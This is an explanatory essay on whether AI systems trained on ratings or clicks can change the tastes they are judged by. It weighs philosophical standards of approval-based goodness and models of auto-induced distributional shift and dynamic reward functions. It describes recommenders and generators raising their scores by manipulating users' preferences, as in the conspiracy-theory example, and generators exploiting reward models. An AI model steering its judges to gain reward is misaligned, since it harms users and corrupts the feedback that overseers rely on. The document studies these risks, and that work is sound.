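# How AI systems can change the tastes by which they are judged

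## What it means for approval to make something good

Many AI systems learn from human approval. Developers of image generators, chatbots and recommender systems (programs that pick what a person sees next on a film site or a social feed) collect ratings, votes or clicks and adjust the system to get more of them. Many philosophers hold that in some fields, such as art, prose style and manners, human approval also partly or wholly determines what is good. Such fields are taste domains. A system in a taste domain can win more approval by making things its judges like or by changing what its judges like. The approval alone does not show which happened, and in a taste domain it is hard to say why the difference matters.

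Suppose a company pays 200 people to score new pictures from its image generator every week on a scale of 1 to 5, and uses the scores to train the generator further. The same 200 people stay all year. The average score rises from 3.4 in January to 4.1 in December.

The pictures may have improved, in which case the panel would have preferred December's pictures even if it had seen them in January. The panel's taste may instead have changed for reasons unrelated to the pictures. For example, films and advertisements may have used more warm light and high gloss that year, and the generator happened to make pictures in that style. Or the pictures themselves may have changed the panel's taste, so that its members came to like gloss only because they had seen fifty weeks of glossy sunsets.

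All of this can be true at once. Suppose the January panel, with its taste unchanged, would have given the December pictures 3.7. Improvement by the old taste then accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7-point rise. The other 0.4 is taste drift, a change over time in how the same judges, or the same kind of judges, respond to the same things. Suppose also that the panel would have given those pictures 3.8 in December if it had never seen the generator's work. Then 0.1 of the drift would have happened anyway, and the other 0.3 is the induced shift, the part that the system caused. Researchers can't observe either of these imaginary panels, so they use stand-ins, such as a frozen reference (here, a set of January pictures that the panel scores again in December) or a comparison group that never met the system.

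### Bridges, jokes and greetings

If engineers were rating bridges instead of a panel rating pictures, their marks could rise for the same reasons, but it would be clear which reason mattered. An engineer's approval is evidence that a bridge is sound. If engineers come to prefer slender decks, and slender decks crack, the engineers are wrong, and a load test will show it.

Approval may be part of what makes some things good, such as jokes and greetings. If nobody would ever laugh at a joke, in any company or mood, it is hard to see what could make it funny. Similarly, whether a greeting is courteous or stiff seems to depend on how the people who use such greetings take it.

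Philosophers disagree about whether amusement makes a joke funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* sets out the main positions. Dispositionalists hold that the funny is whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. Robust realists hold that funniness doesn't depend on anyone's amusement, which is at best a way of detecting it. Fitting-attitude theorists take a middle position. They explain funniness in terms of amusement, but allow that even normal people in standard conditions can be amused at the wrong things.

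The underlying disagreement goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious actions, but disagree about which fact explains the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* follows the philosopher Crispin Wright and applies the same contrast to colour and shape. On Wright's account, the judgments of a normal, attentive observer in good light determine what counts as red, whereas judgments of shape only track the shape. Measuring a tile's sides and angles can show that it isn't square, even if someone looked carefully and judged that it was.

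Qualities on the colour side of this contrast are response-dependent: a thing has them because suitable people respond to it in a certain way under suitable conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, as Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, recounts. The usual schema, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, runs:

*A thing has the quality M exactly when a subject S, placed in circumstances C, would react to it with response R.*

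For the funny, the response R is amusement. The conditions C must have some content of their own, such as daylight, sobriety or attention, and can't just be "whatever it takes to get it right". Otherwise we could write "a shape is circular if and only if perfect trackers of circularity, in perfect conditions for tracking it, would believe that it is". This is true, but only because it defines the conditions by whether they lead to correct beliefs about circularity, and a shape is circular or not whatever anyone believes.

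The response must also have the right cause. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, counts something as humorous if it is disposed to produce mirth in appropriate people through their understanding of it, and not for ulterior reasons. Even if approval can make a picture good, the company learns nothing about the pictures from a panel member who gives every one a 5 to finish early.

Any use of the schema therefore needs a standard that specifies whose approval counts, under what conditions and at what time. Philosophers disagree about whose approval counts. For the panel, though, the time is already a problem, because "the panel would approve" may not mean the same thing in December as it did in January.

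Most real domains include some qualities that approval may settle and others that it does not. Readers' responses may settle whether an essay's style is good, but not whether its factual claims are true. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image generator with a portrait scorer that rewards facial attractiveness and also checks for the wrong number of fingers. Six-fingered hands would still be wrong if raters stopped minding them, but if raters came to admire a different kind of face, it is much less clear that anyone would have made a mistake. A single score from such a system can hide which of these changes has happened.

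### How approval gets into a system

For an image generator, the process starts with a group of people, the rater pool, who score pictures made from a prompt (a written request) or pick the better of two. Since they can't judge every picture that comes up in training, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts. In the method Xu and colleagues used, the generator then makes a group of pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator toward pictures like those that scored above the group's average.

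With marks from 1 to 5, the reward model simply learns to predict the mark. Pairwise choices need a formula to turn votes into scores, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the score of a picture for prompt *c*, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers picture *w* to picture *l*. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when *w* leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two.

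The formula uses only the difference between scores. If the panel's raters became more generous to every picture by the same amount, their marks on a scale would rise, but their pairwise votes would stay the same. The formula also has no term for the date, so a vote from last spring and a vote from this winter count as reports of the same taste.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the panel. The team trained a reward model on about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on Arena, a public site where people compare AI outputs. They combined it with automated checks on whether a picture matched its prompt, and used the combination to train an existing generator, FLUX.2-dev. The new version scored 69 points above the original on Arena's leaderboard, which is based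 on blind comparisons by users. Because these users compare pictures side by side, general leniency cannot explain the lead. But the lead does not show whether the voters of April 2025 would also have preferred the new version.

Their work also shows that a predicted score can rise without anyone's approval rising. When they trained the generator against the reward model alone, the predicted score kept climbing while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell, because the generator had found weaknesses in the prediction. This cannot happen in the example, where the panel gives its marks in person.

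Recommender systems mostly don't ask people what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how developers train them to predict clicks, views and other engagement, on the assumption that behaviour is a fair proxy for what people want. The social network X released code for its feed in January 2026, and according to PPC Land, the code ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement. Such a system affects people by selecting what they see, and it need not create anything new.

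### Five things that studies measure

Research on AI and taste measures five different things, and readers easily confuse them. In the panel's case, they would be output (the pictures the generator makes), choice (the pictures members choose to open or hang on a wall), rating (the marks they give), own production (the pictures they paint or take themselves) and taste (what they like). Taste is a lasting disposition to like some things more than others, and any of the other four can change without a change in taste.

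Changes in a system's output are the easiest to separate from changes in people's tastes. Ban and colleagues saw their generator drift toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Training caused that drift, and it isn't evidence that anyone had come to like cartoons less.

People's choices can differ widely from their tastes, even though the two seem close. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) showed 237 people the names of musicians they did not know, along with notes about who else liked them, and asked how likely they were to check each one out. About five days later, on average, participants returned to hear songs by some of these musicians and rate them. Their willingness to try a musician was only weakly correlated with how much they liked the music. The notes about friends had some effect on what people wanted to try, but that effect did not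 carry over to what they enjoyed.

Social feeds show a similar gap. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected for them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

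A person's stated preference may not be their real one. People may report the taste they would like to have, and a short list of interests leaves a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared stated interests with clicks for 698 users of a news recommender. The stated interests included the category a person clicked most 77 percent of the time, but they missed most of the breadth of that person's reading. The overlap between stated interests and most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

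Ratings come closer still, and they are what the panel supplies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write person *i*'s rating of film *m* as a sum:

$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

The terms stand for the film's common appeal, how generously the person uses the scale, the personal match between person and film, and the noise of the occasion (mood, companions, the difficulty of turning an evening into stars). Generosity is separate from taste, so if the panel's members only grew friendlier toward the company, *μ* would rise and lift the average from 3.4 to 4.1 with no change in what anybody likes. In the example, we calculated with the ratings, including the induced shift of 0.3, as if they measured taste directly.

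The noise in people's ratings is large. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties rate photographs from 1 to 5, then rate 45 of the photographs again more than two weeks later. When an AI system trained on each person's other ratings predicted the original ratings, it was off by a little over half a point on average, and people's own second ratings were off by more. Some of the difference may be real change, but the study wasn't designed to alter anyone's taste. In a before-and-after comparison with no control group, this kind of variation could easily be mistaken for influence.

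Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) draws the fairly strong conclusion from such findings that a rating reflects the perspective a person happened to take and generally does not measure one true degree of preference.

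Still, people seem to have a fairly durable sense of what they will like, and their ratings reflect a good deal of it. Chen and colleagues used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases, members rated the film at least a day later. Their guesses correlated 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Some members had actually rated the film years earlier and forgotten it. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced. Trained recommenders did about as well on these old, much-rated films, so part of the agreement must come from the films' general appeal.

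What people make is a weaker guide to their taste than it seems. People pick up words without liking them. A designer may make glossy posters because clients pay for them, and a student may write in a chatbot's cadence because its phrases come to mind first. Someone can also come to love a style without ever trying to produce it.

A shift in any of the other four measures is still some evidence about taste, because people tend to choose, praise and imitate what they like. The evidence is much stronger when the same people judge the same things before using the system and again some time afterward, away from it, and when a comparison group that did not use it shows no such change.

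### What has gone wrong, if anything

Even if a careful study established that the generator changed what the panel likes, it would still be unclear what the generator, or the company, had done wrong.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Her earlier self might have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask which of Alice's preferences should have authority when her earlier and later selves endorse different outcomes.

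Alice's case is easier than the panel's in one respect, because a doctor can tell her that her diet harms her, however she has come to feel about it. Nobody can show in the same way that the pictures are bad. If the panel's approval is what makes pictures good, then the December pictures are as good as the December panel finds them, and the panel can't be overrating them. The company also got what it wanted, which was pictures that the panel would approve of.

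The January taste isn't clearly a better measure, because it had causes too, among them the previous year's films and advertisements, and few people think a public must keep the taste it started with. Painters and comedians usually get credit for bringing an audience round to something new. The problem may be how the taste changed, in which case one needs criteria for telling corruption from ordinary change. Or it may be how the company uses the marks. *Position* (2025) observes that fitting an image generator to collective taste can end up fitting its users to the generator, and a company in that position would be mistaking its own influence for praise. That is a good reason to distrust the 4.1 as a measure of progress since January, but it does not show that the December panel is wrong about the pictures.

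## Philosophical arguments: whose approval counts, and when

Applied to goodness, and with the time added, the schema for response-dependent qualities reads:

*x is good if and only if judges J, under conditions C at time T, would approve of x.*

There are four main ways to fill in J, C and T.

- Present public: *x is good at time t if and only if the public as it is at t, looking attentively, would approve of x.*
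- Fixed date: *x is good at any time if and only if the public as it was on a chosen date, looking attentively, would approve of x.*
- Ideal judges: *x is good if and only if the best-qualified judges, in conditions that let them take the work in, would approve of x.*
- Relative: *x is good for community G at time t if and only if the members of G at t, looking attentively, would approve of x. Nothing is good except for some community.*

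Suppose that on Monday night everyone in the world takes a pill that makes them love a picture of a jetty. The picture has hung in a hotel corridor for years, and until then everyone found it dull. The picture itself doesn't change. The pill has no other effect, so everyone's eyesight, memory and intelligence are unharmed. The new taste is permanent, and nobody regrets it. People can still point out the flat grey light and the empty middle of the canvas, but now they love the light.

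### The public as it is now

By the present-public standard, the picture became good overnight. The public was right about it on both days, since on Monday the picture was in fact dull. This is hard to accept, because it seems that a picture can't improve while it hangs untouched in a corridor.

The same verdict is more plausible for comedy. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, asks whether *The Simpsons* would still be funny if everyone's sense of humour changed so much that it no longer amused anybody, and thinks most of us would say no. On this view "funny" is flexible. When we apply it to an imagined situation, it picks out what would amuse the people in that situation, regardless of what amuses us. "Tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable" seem to work the same way.

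Greetings may be the clearest case. If the pill made everyone feel warmly welcomed by a raised eyebrow, a raised eyebrow would be a warm welcome. So the present-public standard could be right about manners and jokes even if it is wrong about paintings. López de Sa defends a flexible account of values in general, but grants that the argument rests on intuitions many people say they don't share.

The standard does leave room for error. Wright (1988) points out in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* that even a judgment about what is funny can be insincere, idiosyncratic or just wrong. A good joke is still funny when everyone is too tired to laugh. By this standard, Tuesday's public could be wrong about the jetty after only a glance, but not after a good long look.

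The best-known theory of this kind comes from a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), whose three contributors did not fully agree. David Lewis's contribution, reprinted as Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis says the theory must also specify what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He denies that the theory makes our opinions about value automatically true. He also denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this.

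Lewis defends the theory by claiming that people investigating values ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. He argues that the theory explains why they ignore it, since it implies that there is no such possibility. Anyone who disagrees, he says, must describe in detail a specific thing that we are disposed to value but that is not a value. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir, 2020) quotes this defence and disputes it.

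The jetty looks like such a story. But Lewis could reply that it persuades only because its readers haven't taken the pill, so they are judging Tuesday's picture by Monday's taste. Someone who had taken the pill would read it as a story about how everybody finally came to love a lovely picture.

Svavarsdóttir gives a more ordinary counterexample. A person can care a great deal about spotless surroundings and still doubt that spotlessness has great value. She concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended the theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though one might still adopt it as a reform of that concept.

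The present-public standard also undercuts an explanation people often give, that they love a picture because it is good. López de Sa reports an argument of Mark Johnston's that flexible properties can't causally explain our general dispositions to respond to things. If being good now just means pleasing us now, then "it pleases us because it is good" is uninformative. On Tuesday everyone loves the jetty because of the pill, and their love makes it good. A company that accepts the present-public standard can still say that its pictures are better than last year's, but it can't use this to explain why people like them more.

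### The public as it was

One solution is to judge an AI system by the tastes people had before it changed them. Philosophers have proposed something similar for colour. If everyone went colour-blind overnight, ripe tomatoes would presumably still be red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Peter Railton's version, on which a thing is red if it is such as to look red to normal humans *as they actually are*, in normal circumstances as they actually are. Crispin Wright's view is much the same, that colour depends on how we would judge if our eyes were still as they actually are. This is called rigidifying the standard, which means that colour still depends on human responses, but on one fixed set of them.

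If the standard is fixed on Monday, the jetty is as dull as it ever was, and everyone is now wrong about it. Most people will welcome the first conclusion, but the second is harder to accept. The people who love the jetty have looked at it carefully and overlooked nothing, and looking further would give them no reason to doubt their judgment. They count as mistaken only because the standard was fixed before their tastes changed.

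The colour formula must also specify a date to give this result, because otherwise the standard changes when real people do. The word "actually" separates real people from imagined ones. While the pill is only a thought experiment, "humans as they actually are" excludes the people who take it. If people really took it, Tuesday's public would be as actual as Monday's, and the December panel is as actual as the January one.

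Monday's taste has no obvious claim to authority except that it came first. A Parisian who fixed the standard in 1860 might have been able to prove that Impressionism would never be good. Tuesday's public could also define "good" by its own responses, as Monday's did, and would then be right to say that the jetty is good. Lewis's discomfort therefore returns, because what people can truly call good still depends on how they happened to be disposed when they fixed the standard.

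Using a fixed date also seems to rule out progress in taste. If people come to love something that Monday's public would never have loved, the standard counts the change as an error, however it came about.

A defender can allow for one kind of progress, discovery. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), observes that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any piece and obscures its merits, and that some showy writing pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. Monday's public may have been wrong about many pictures it had barely looked at. If the standard is what those people would approve of after long acquaintance, later audiences can find merits that the earlier public missed. For example, the Parisians of 1860 might have come to like Monet's work after living with it for long enough.

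I think this reply only partly succeeds, because looking at hundreds of Monets can also change a person's taste. At some point, the Parisians of 1860 would be learning to like something new rather than discovering what they already liked.

Wright's work on colour contains a similar puzzle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in the dark. To judge its colour we have to turn on the light, and in the light it turns green. Wright's solution is to let judgments settle the colour only once the right conditions hold:

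*If conditions C hold, then: x is green if and only if S judges that x is green.*

The formula does not cover the chameleon in the dark. With taste, long acquaintance plays the role of the light, but it changes the observer instead of the thing observed. On a parallel formula, once people have had long acquaintance with a work, it would be good if and only if they approve of it. That lets the people changed by the acquaintance decide whether the work is good, which the fixed date was supposed to prevent.

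A more modest defence treats the date at which taste is fixed as a convention. A price index can compare today's prices with those of 2015 without implying that the 2015 prices were correct. A fixed taste can likewise serve as a baseline for measuring change, but under this defence it is no longer a standard of what is good.

### Ideal judges

Hume observes that people don't stick to the proverb that it is fruitless to dispute about tastes. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a poet few people now read, level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Some people's responses must therefore count for more than others'.

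Hume says a true judge has five qualities. Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Practice is long experience of the art in question, and comparison is familiarity with different kinds and degrees of excellence in it. A true judge is also free from prejudice, and has the good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

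Hume illustrates delicacy by retelling a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key proves that the kinsmen tasted something real, but not that the wine was good or that a hint of leather makes wine worse.

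This limits what the five marks can do about the pill. If the true judges took it too, they would still notice as much as ever, have the same experience of other pictures, have no stake in the hotel, and reason as well as they did on Monday. Nothing like the key would turn up to prove them wrong. If a true judge needs only the five marks, then the jetty became good on Tuesday and nobody is wrong, which is also the result on the present-public standard.

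Besides the marks, Hume can appeal to the judge's health. He says that a man with a fever would not insist on his own palate as a judge of flavours, and that only a sound state of the organ can give us a true standard. He also says that some qualities please us because of the "original structure of the internal fabric". A pill that altered this structure might disqualify everyone who took it, in which case the jetty would still be dull and the public would be wrong. That verdict conflicts with another intuition, that people who love something with full awareness need nobody's permission, and it is even stranger if no qualified judge is left alive.

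But fever is an illness, while the pill is harmless. After a few generations, a doctor might see no reason to call the pill's effect a disorder.

Wright's 1988 paper helps explain why the word "sound" can't settle this. Claims such as "a thing is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances" can be read in two ways, a suggestion Wright credits to Johnston. If "normal" means statistically usual, our responses make things red. If it means that nothing is preventing the observer from detecting red, the thing is already red and our responses only reflect it.

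On the statistical reading, everyone who took the pill is normal by Tuesday. On the other reading, they are abnormal only if the jetty's dullness is a fact that the pill hides from them, in which case approval never made the picture good or bad. Someone who wants approval to settle whether the picture is good, and also wants to call the pill a corruption, has to say whose approval counts without appealing to a prior fact about the picture. They could choose the people as they were on Monday, but would then face the objections to fixed dates.

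Hume's test of time has the same difficulty. Hume says that Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London, whereas authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular only for a while. The jetty has pleased people for one day, so it hasn't passed yet. If the pill's effect lasts for two thousand years, the jetty will eventually pass a test that counts only years of admiration, but not one that also requires admiration from people who never took the pill.

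#### Whether the judges are defined in a circle

If good works are the ones that true judges like, and true judges are the people who like good works, the standard is empty. Hume replies that whether someone has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence like any other. This reply works fairly well for practice and for delicacy, which one can test by hiding a key in a barrel of wine and seeing whether a taster notices the iron. It works less well for comparison, because Hume wants a judge who knows "superior beauties", and somebody has to say which beauties those are.

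Wright found a more serious version of the problem in ethics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the best judgment about whether a remark was culpably insensitive has to come from a morally suitable person, and we can't say who is suitable without assuming some of the moral facts that the person's judgment was supposed to settle. A definition of ideal judges that included "has good taste" would fail in the same way, though most of Hume's marks of a good judge avoid this problem.

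Hume also appeals to rules of art, which are generalizations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. A critic can cite these rules to convince a doubter, much as Sancho's kinsmen could point to the key. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* treats the rules and the joint verdict of true judges as two separate standards, and examines why Hume gave both. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, defends the true judges by comparing them to judges in common-law traditions. The comparison may make the circularity seem less damaging, since courts recognize competent judges even though they rely on precedents that earlier judges set.

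#### Whether the judges would agree

Hume concedes that even good judges differ in temperament and in the customs of their time. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume calls such preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them, so a reader who moves from Ovid to Horace is neither correcting a mistake nor making one.

One way to build this concession into the standard is to require unanimity:

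$$x \succ y \iff x \succ_i y \ \text{ for every ideal judge } i$$

Under this rule, *x* is better than *y* only if every ideal judge prefers it. Milton can still be better than Ogilby, but if the judges disagree about Ovid and Horace, neither is better. The rule gives an awkward result if half of the ideal judges take the pill and come to prefer the jetty to a Vermeer, because neither picture is then better than the other. Changing those judges would not make the jetty good, but it would no longer count as worse than the Vermeer.

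#### Why anyone else should care

Even if the ideal judges exist and agree, a person who enjoys the jetty can ask why the judges' preferences should matter to anyone else. Jerrold Levinson regards this as the real problem with Hume's essay. Some experts would get more out of a Vermeer, but that seems to be a fact about the experts rather than a reason for other people to prefer it.

Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time. Ideal critics are people whose sensibilities have developed far enough to appreciate these works fully, so their preferences are evidence about which works can reward us most. An ordinary person has a reason to listen to them because greater enjoyment is probably available. Hume thought many people could get some of this enjoyment, since they relish a fine stroke once someone points it out.

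This is a good reason for following critics in ordinary life, but it is a weak objection to the pill. If Tuesday's public gets as much from the jetty as anyone ever got from a Vermeer, and without years of study, the promise of greater enjoyment gives that public no reason to want its old taste back. Levinson's defender would have to argue that the new enjoyment is shallower or less worth having, which is not part of the pill's description.

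Levinson later raised a problem for people who try to become ideal critics. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail and that the problem may not be real.

The gap between knowing a standard and caring about it is easier to see in etiquette. In the 1989 symposium, Michael Smith discusses Philippa Foot's example of the rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. A person can recognize this rule and have no wish to follow it. Smith calls the further step embracing the norm, and recognizing what ideal judges prefer doesn't guarantee that someone will take that step.

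Svavarsdóttir suggests another reason why a correct verdict may not move people. Perhaps the point of asking whether something is valuable is to do the thinking and feeling oneself. An oracle who announced the answer would then be unwelcome, because it would spoil the inquiry.

### Each community by its own lights

The relative standard gives no single verdict. The jetty is good for Tuesday's public and was dull for Monday's, and neither public is wrong. This conflicts with the intuition that people with different tastes can really disagree. Suppose that Ada slept through Monday night and missed the pill. On Wednesday she tells a friend that the jetty is dull, and the friend says that it is wonderful. They seem to be contradicting each other, but by the relative standard each may be right about what is good for people like herself. Ada is wrong by the present-public standard, but she is the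 only person who is right by the standard fixed on Monday.

The relative standard is attractive because people's dispositions often don't converge. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If a value has to appeal to all of us, very little may qualify, but if it only has to appeal to some of us, each group may have its own set of values. The second result is plausible for humour. Wright notes that two people can disagree about whether something is funny because they have different senses of humour, without either being ignorant, prejudiced or confused.

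Relativists still have to say what kind of fact "the jetty is good" reports. In *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value*, Wright (2021) responds to Daan Evers's argument that relativists face overlooked difficulties about the nature of such facts. These difficulties all depend on the assumption that evaluative language represents how things are, so a relativist could try to avoid them by rejecting it.

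We also have to decide what counts as one community. If people join a new community whenever their taste changes, nobody's taste can ever get worse, because each change only moves them into a group that approves of its own choices. If they remain the same community, we still have to decide at which date its approval counts.

Hardly anyone would extend this tolerance to cruelty. Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". Hume draws a similar line within art, saying that we should make allowances for our ancestors' ruffs but that a poem is worse for presenting vicious conduct without disapproval. A pill that made everyone enjoy a cruel joke might make the joke funny without making it acceptable.

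### What follows for a system

An image generator that changes its panel's taste has part of the pill's effect, but slowly rather than overnight. In the example, the December panel gave the December pictures 4.1, and the January panel would have given them 3.7. Ignoring noise in the marks, the standards apply to those numbers as follows.

| Standard | Score that counts for the December pictures | Can changing the judges make the output good? |
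|---|---|---|
| Present public | 4.1 | Yes |
| Fixed in January | 3.7 | No, it can only make the output seem good |
| Ideal judges, qualified by Hume's five marks alone | Neither, unless the panel qualifies | Yes, if the system changes the qualified judges too |
| Ideal judges with their taste as it was before the system | Neither | No, it can only make the output seem good |
| Relative | 4.1 for the December panel, 3.7 for the January panel | Yes, but only for the people it changed |

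Under the present-public standard, old pictures can become better without being changed. Suppose the panel rescored some January pictures in December and raised their average from 3.4 to 3.6. If the marks reflected taste, those pictures would count as better in December than in January. The company could fairly say that its archive had improved, but it would have no reason to credit its engineers with the improvement.

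Developers choose among these standards, knowingly or not. A reward model trained on January's marks and never updated applies roughly the January standard, with any errors it made in learning those marks. Retraining it every month makes the standard follow changes in the public's taste. Hiring experienced art directors as raters is a step toward ideal judges, though the art directors may use the same generator as everybody else. Training a separate reward model for each group of users comes closest to the relative standard.

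A further option is to judge the pictures by what the panel would have liked in December if it had never seen the generator's work. In the example, the December pictures then score 3.8. This standard lets taste change with films, fashions and age but excludes the system's own influence, so a system can't raise its score by changing its judges' tastes. However, it also excludes any help the system gave people in noticing what they had missed, which Hume expected of a good critic. Keeping that help while excluding the system's other effects would require a test of which influences on taste are legitimate.

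## Mathematical models of a system and its judges changing each other

Researchers have built two families of mathematical model that could explain why an image generator would change its panel's taste. In the first, a system can score higher by changing its judges, so training that rewards high scores can lead it to do so. In the second, the system only learns to make more of what people pick, but people get used to what they see, and their taste drifts even though the training doesn't reward the drift. A developer could try to remove the incentive to change judges in the first case, but the second has no such incentive.

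### Raising a score by changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting the same users, or because its recommendations have made the users easier to predict. The paper calls the second kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself caused. Such shifts can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicted.

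A recommender can shift the overall tastes of its users by changing individuals' interests or by driving some individuals away. Suppose 150 of the panel's 200 picture raters give the generator's pictures a 4 and the other 50 give them a 2, for an average of 3.5. If those 50 get fed up and quit, the average rises to 4.0, though nobody's taste has changed.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the score. They call the incentive hidden if the learning method would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the strategy is too hard to find.

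One test of this used a deliberately simple problem. A program has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes less variable on the next turn and so easier to guess. A program that learns to guess above 0.5 gets a worse score now but an easier task later.

Ordinary training did not produce this behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way could fail the test badly, although the measure of success had not changed. The added step compares results over a longer period, so it can favour copies whose earlier actions made later success easier. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition made users' interests drift earlier, faster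 and further.

The picture company could set up a similar selection process by accident. Suppose it gives each of several generators its own panel, trains each generator only on the current week's marks, and every quarter keeps the one with the highest marks. The quarterly comparison might reward a generator for changing its panel's taste, even though the weekly training doesn't.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates each learner through separate copies of its environment so that it leaves each copy before it can benefit from any change it made there. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender. They also distinguish hiding an incentive to change people from rewarding a system for keeping people the same. They often prefer hiding the incentive, because people should still be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

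### When the reward function changes

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over a horizon of *H* steps. The model cannot represent a judge whose taste changes, because *R* is fixed.

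Carroll and colleagues, whose example of Alice and her soothing health assistant came up earlier, extend it to a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle, \qquad T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

The new symbol *θ* stands for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they rate things, including tastes, beliefs and moods. *Θ* is the set of possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function, written *R* with subscript *θ*. The rule *T* now gives the probability that action *a* changes the world's state from *s* to *s′* and the person's cognitive state from *θ* to *θ′*. For the panel, *θ* would be its current taste, *a* would be the next batch of pictures, and the reward would be the marks a panel with that taste would give.

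The same step may now score differently under two tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every taste the person could come to have, because someone must then decide which taste should count before any policy can be called best.

Their main example is Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories. At each step a recommender can show him conspiracy material or do nothing. The first showing turns him into a believer, and he remains one for as long as the material keeps coming. Bob as he is now rates a showing at −100, while Bob as a believer rates it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the recommender collects whatever rating Bob would give at the time. The total from always showing the material is then

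$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

The recommender breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three, and gains 800 over ten. Influencing Bob produces a net gain whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, even though he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, predictable consequences and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. Changing someone lowers the reward only temporarily, so the gains over enough later steps outweigh the loss.

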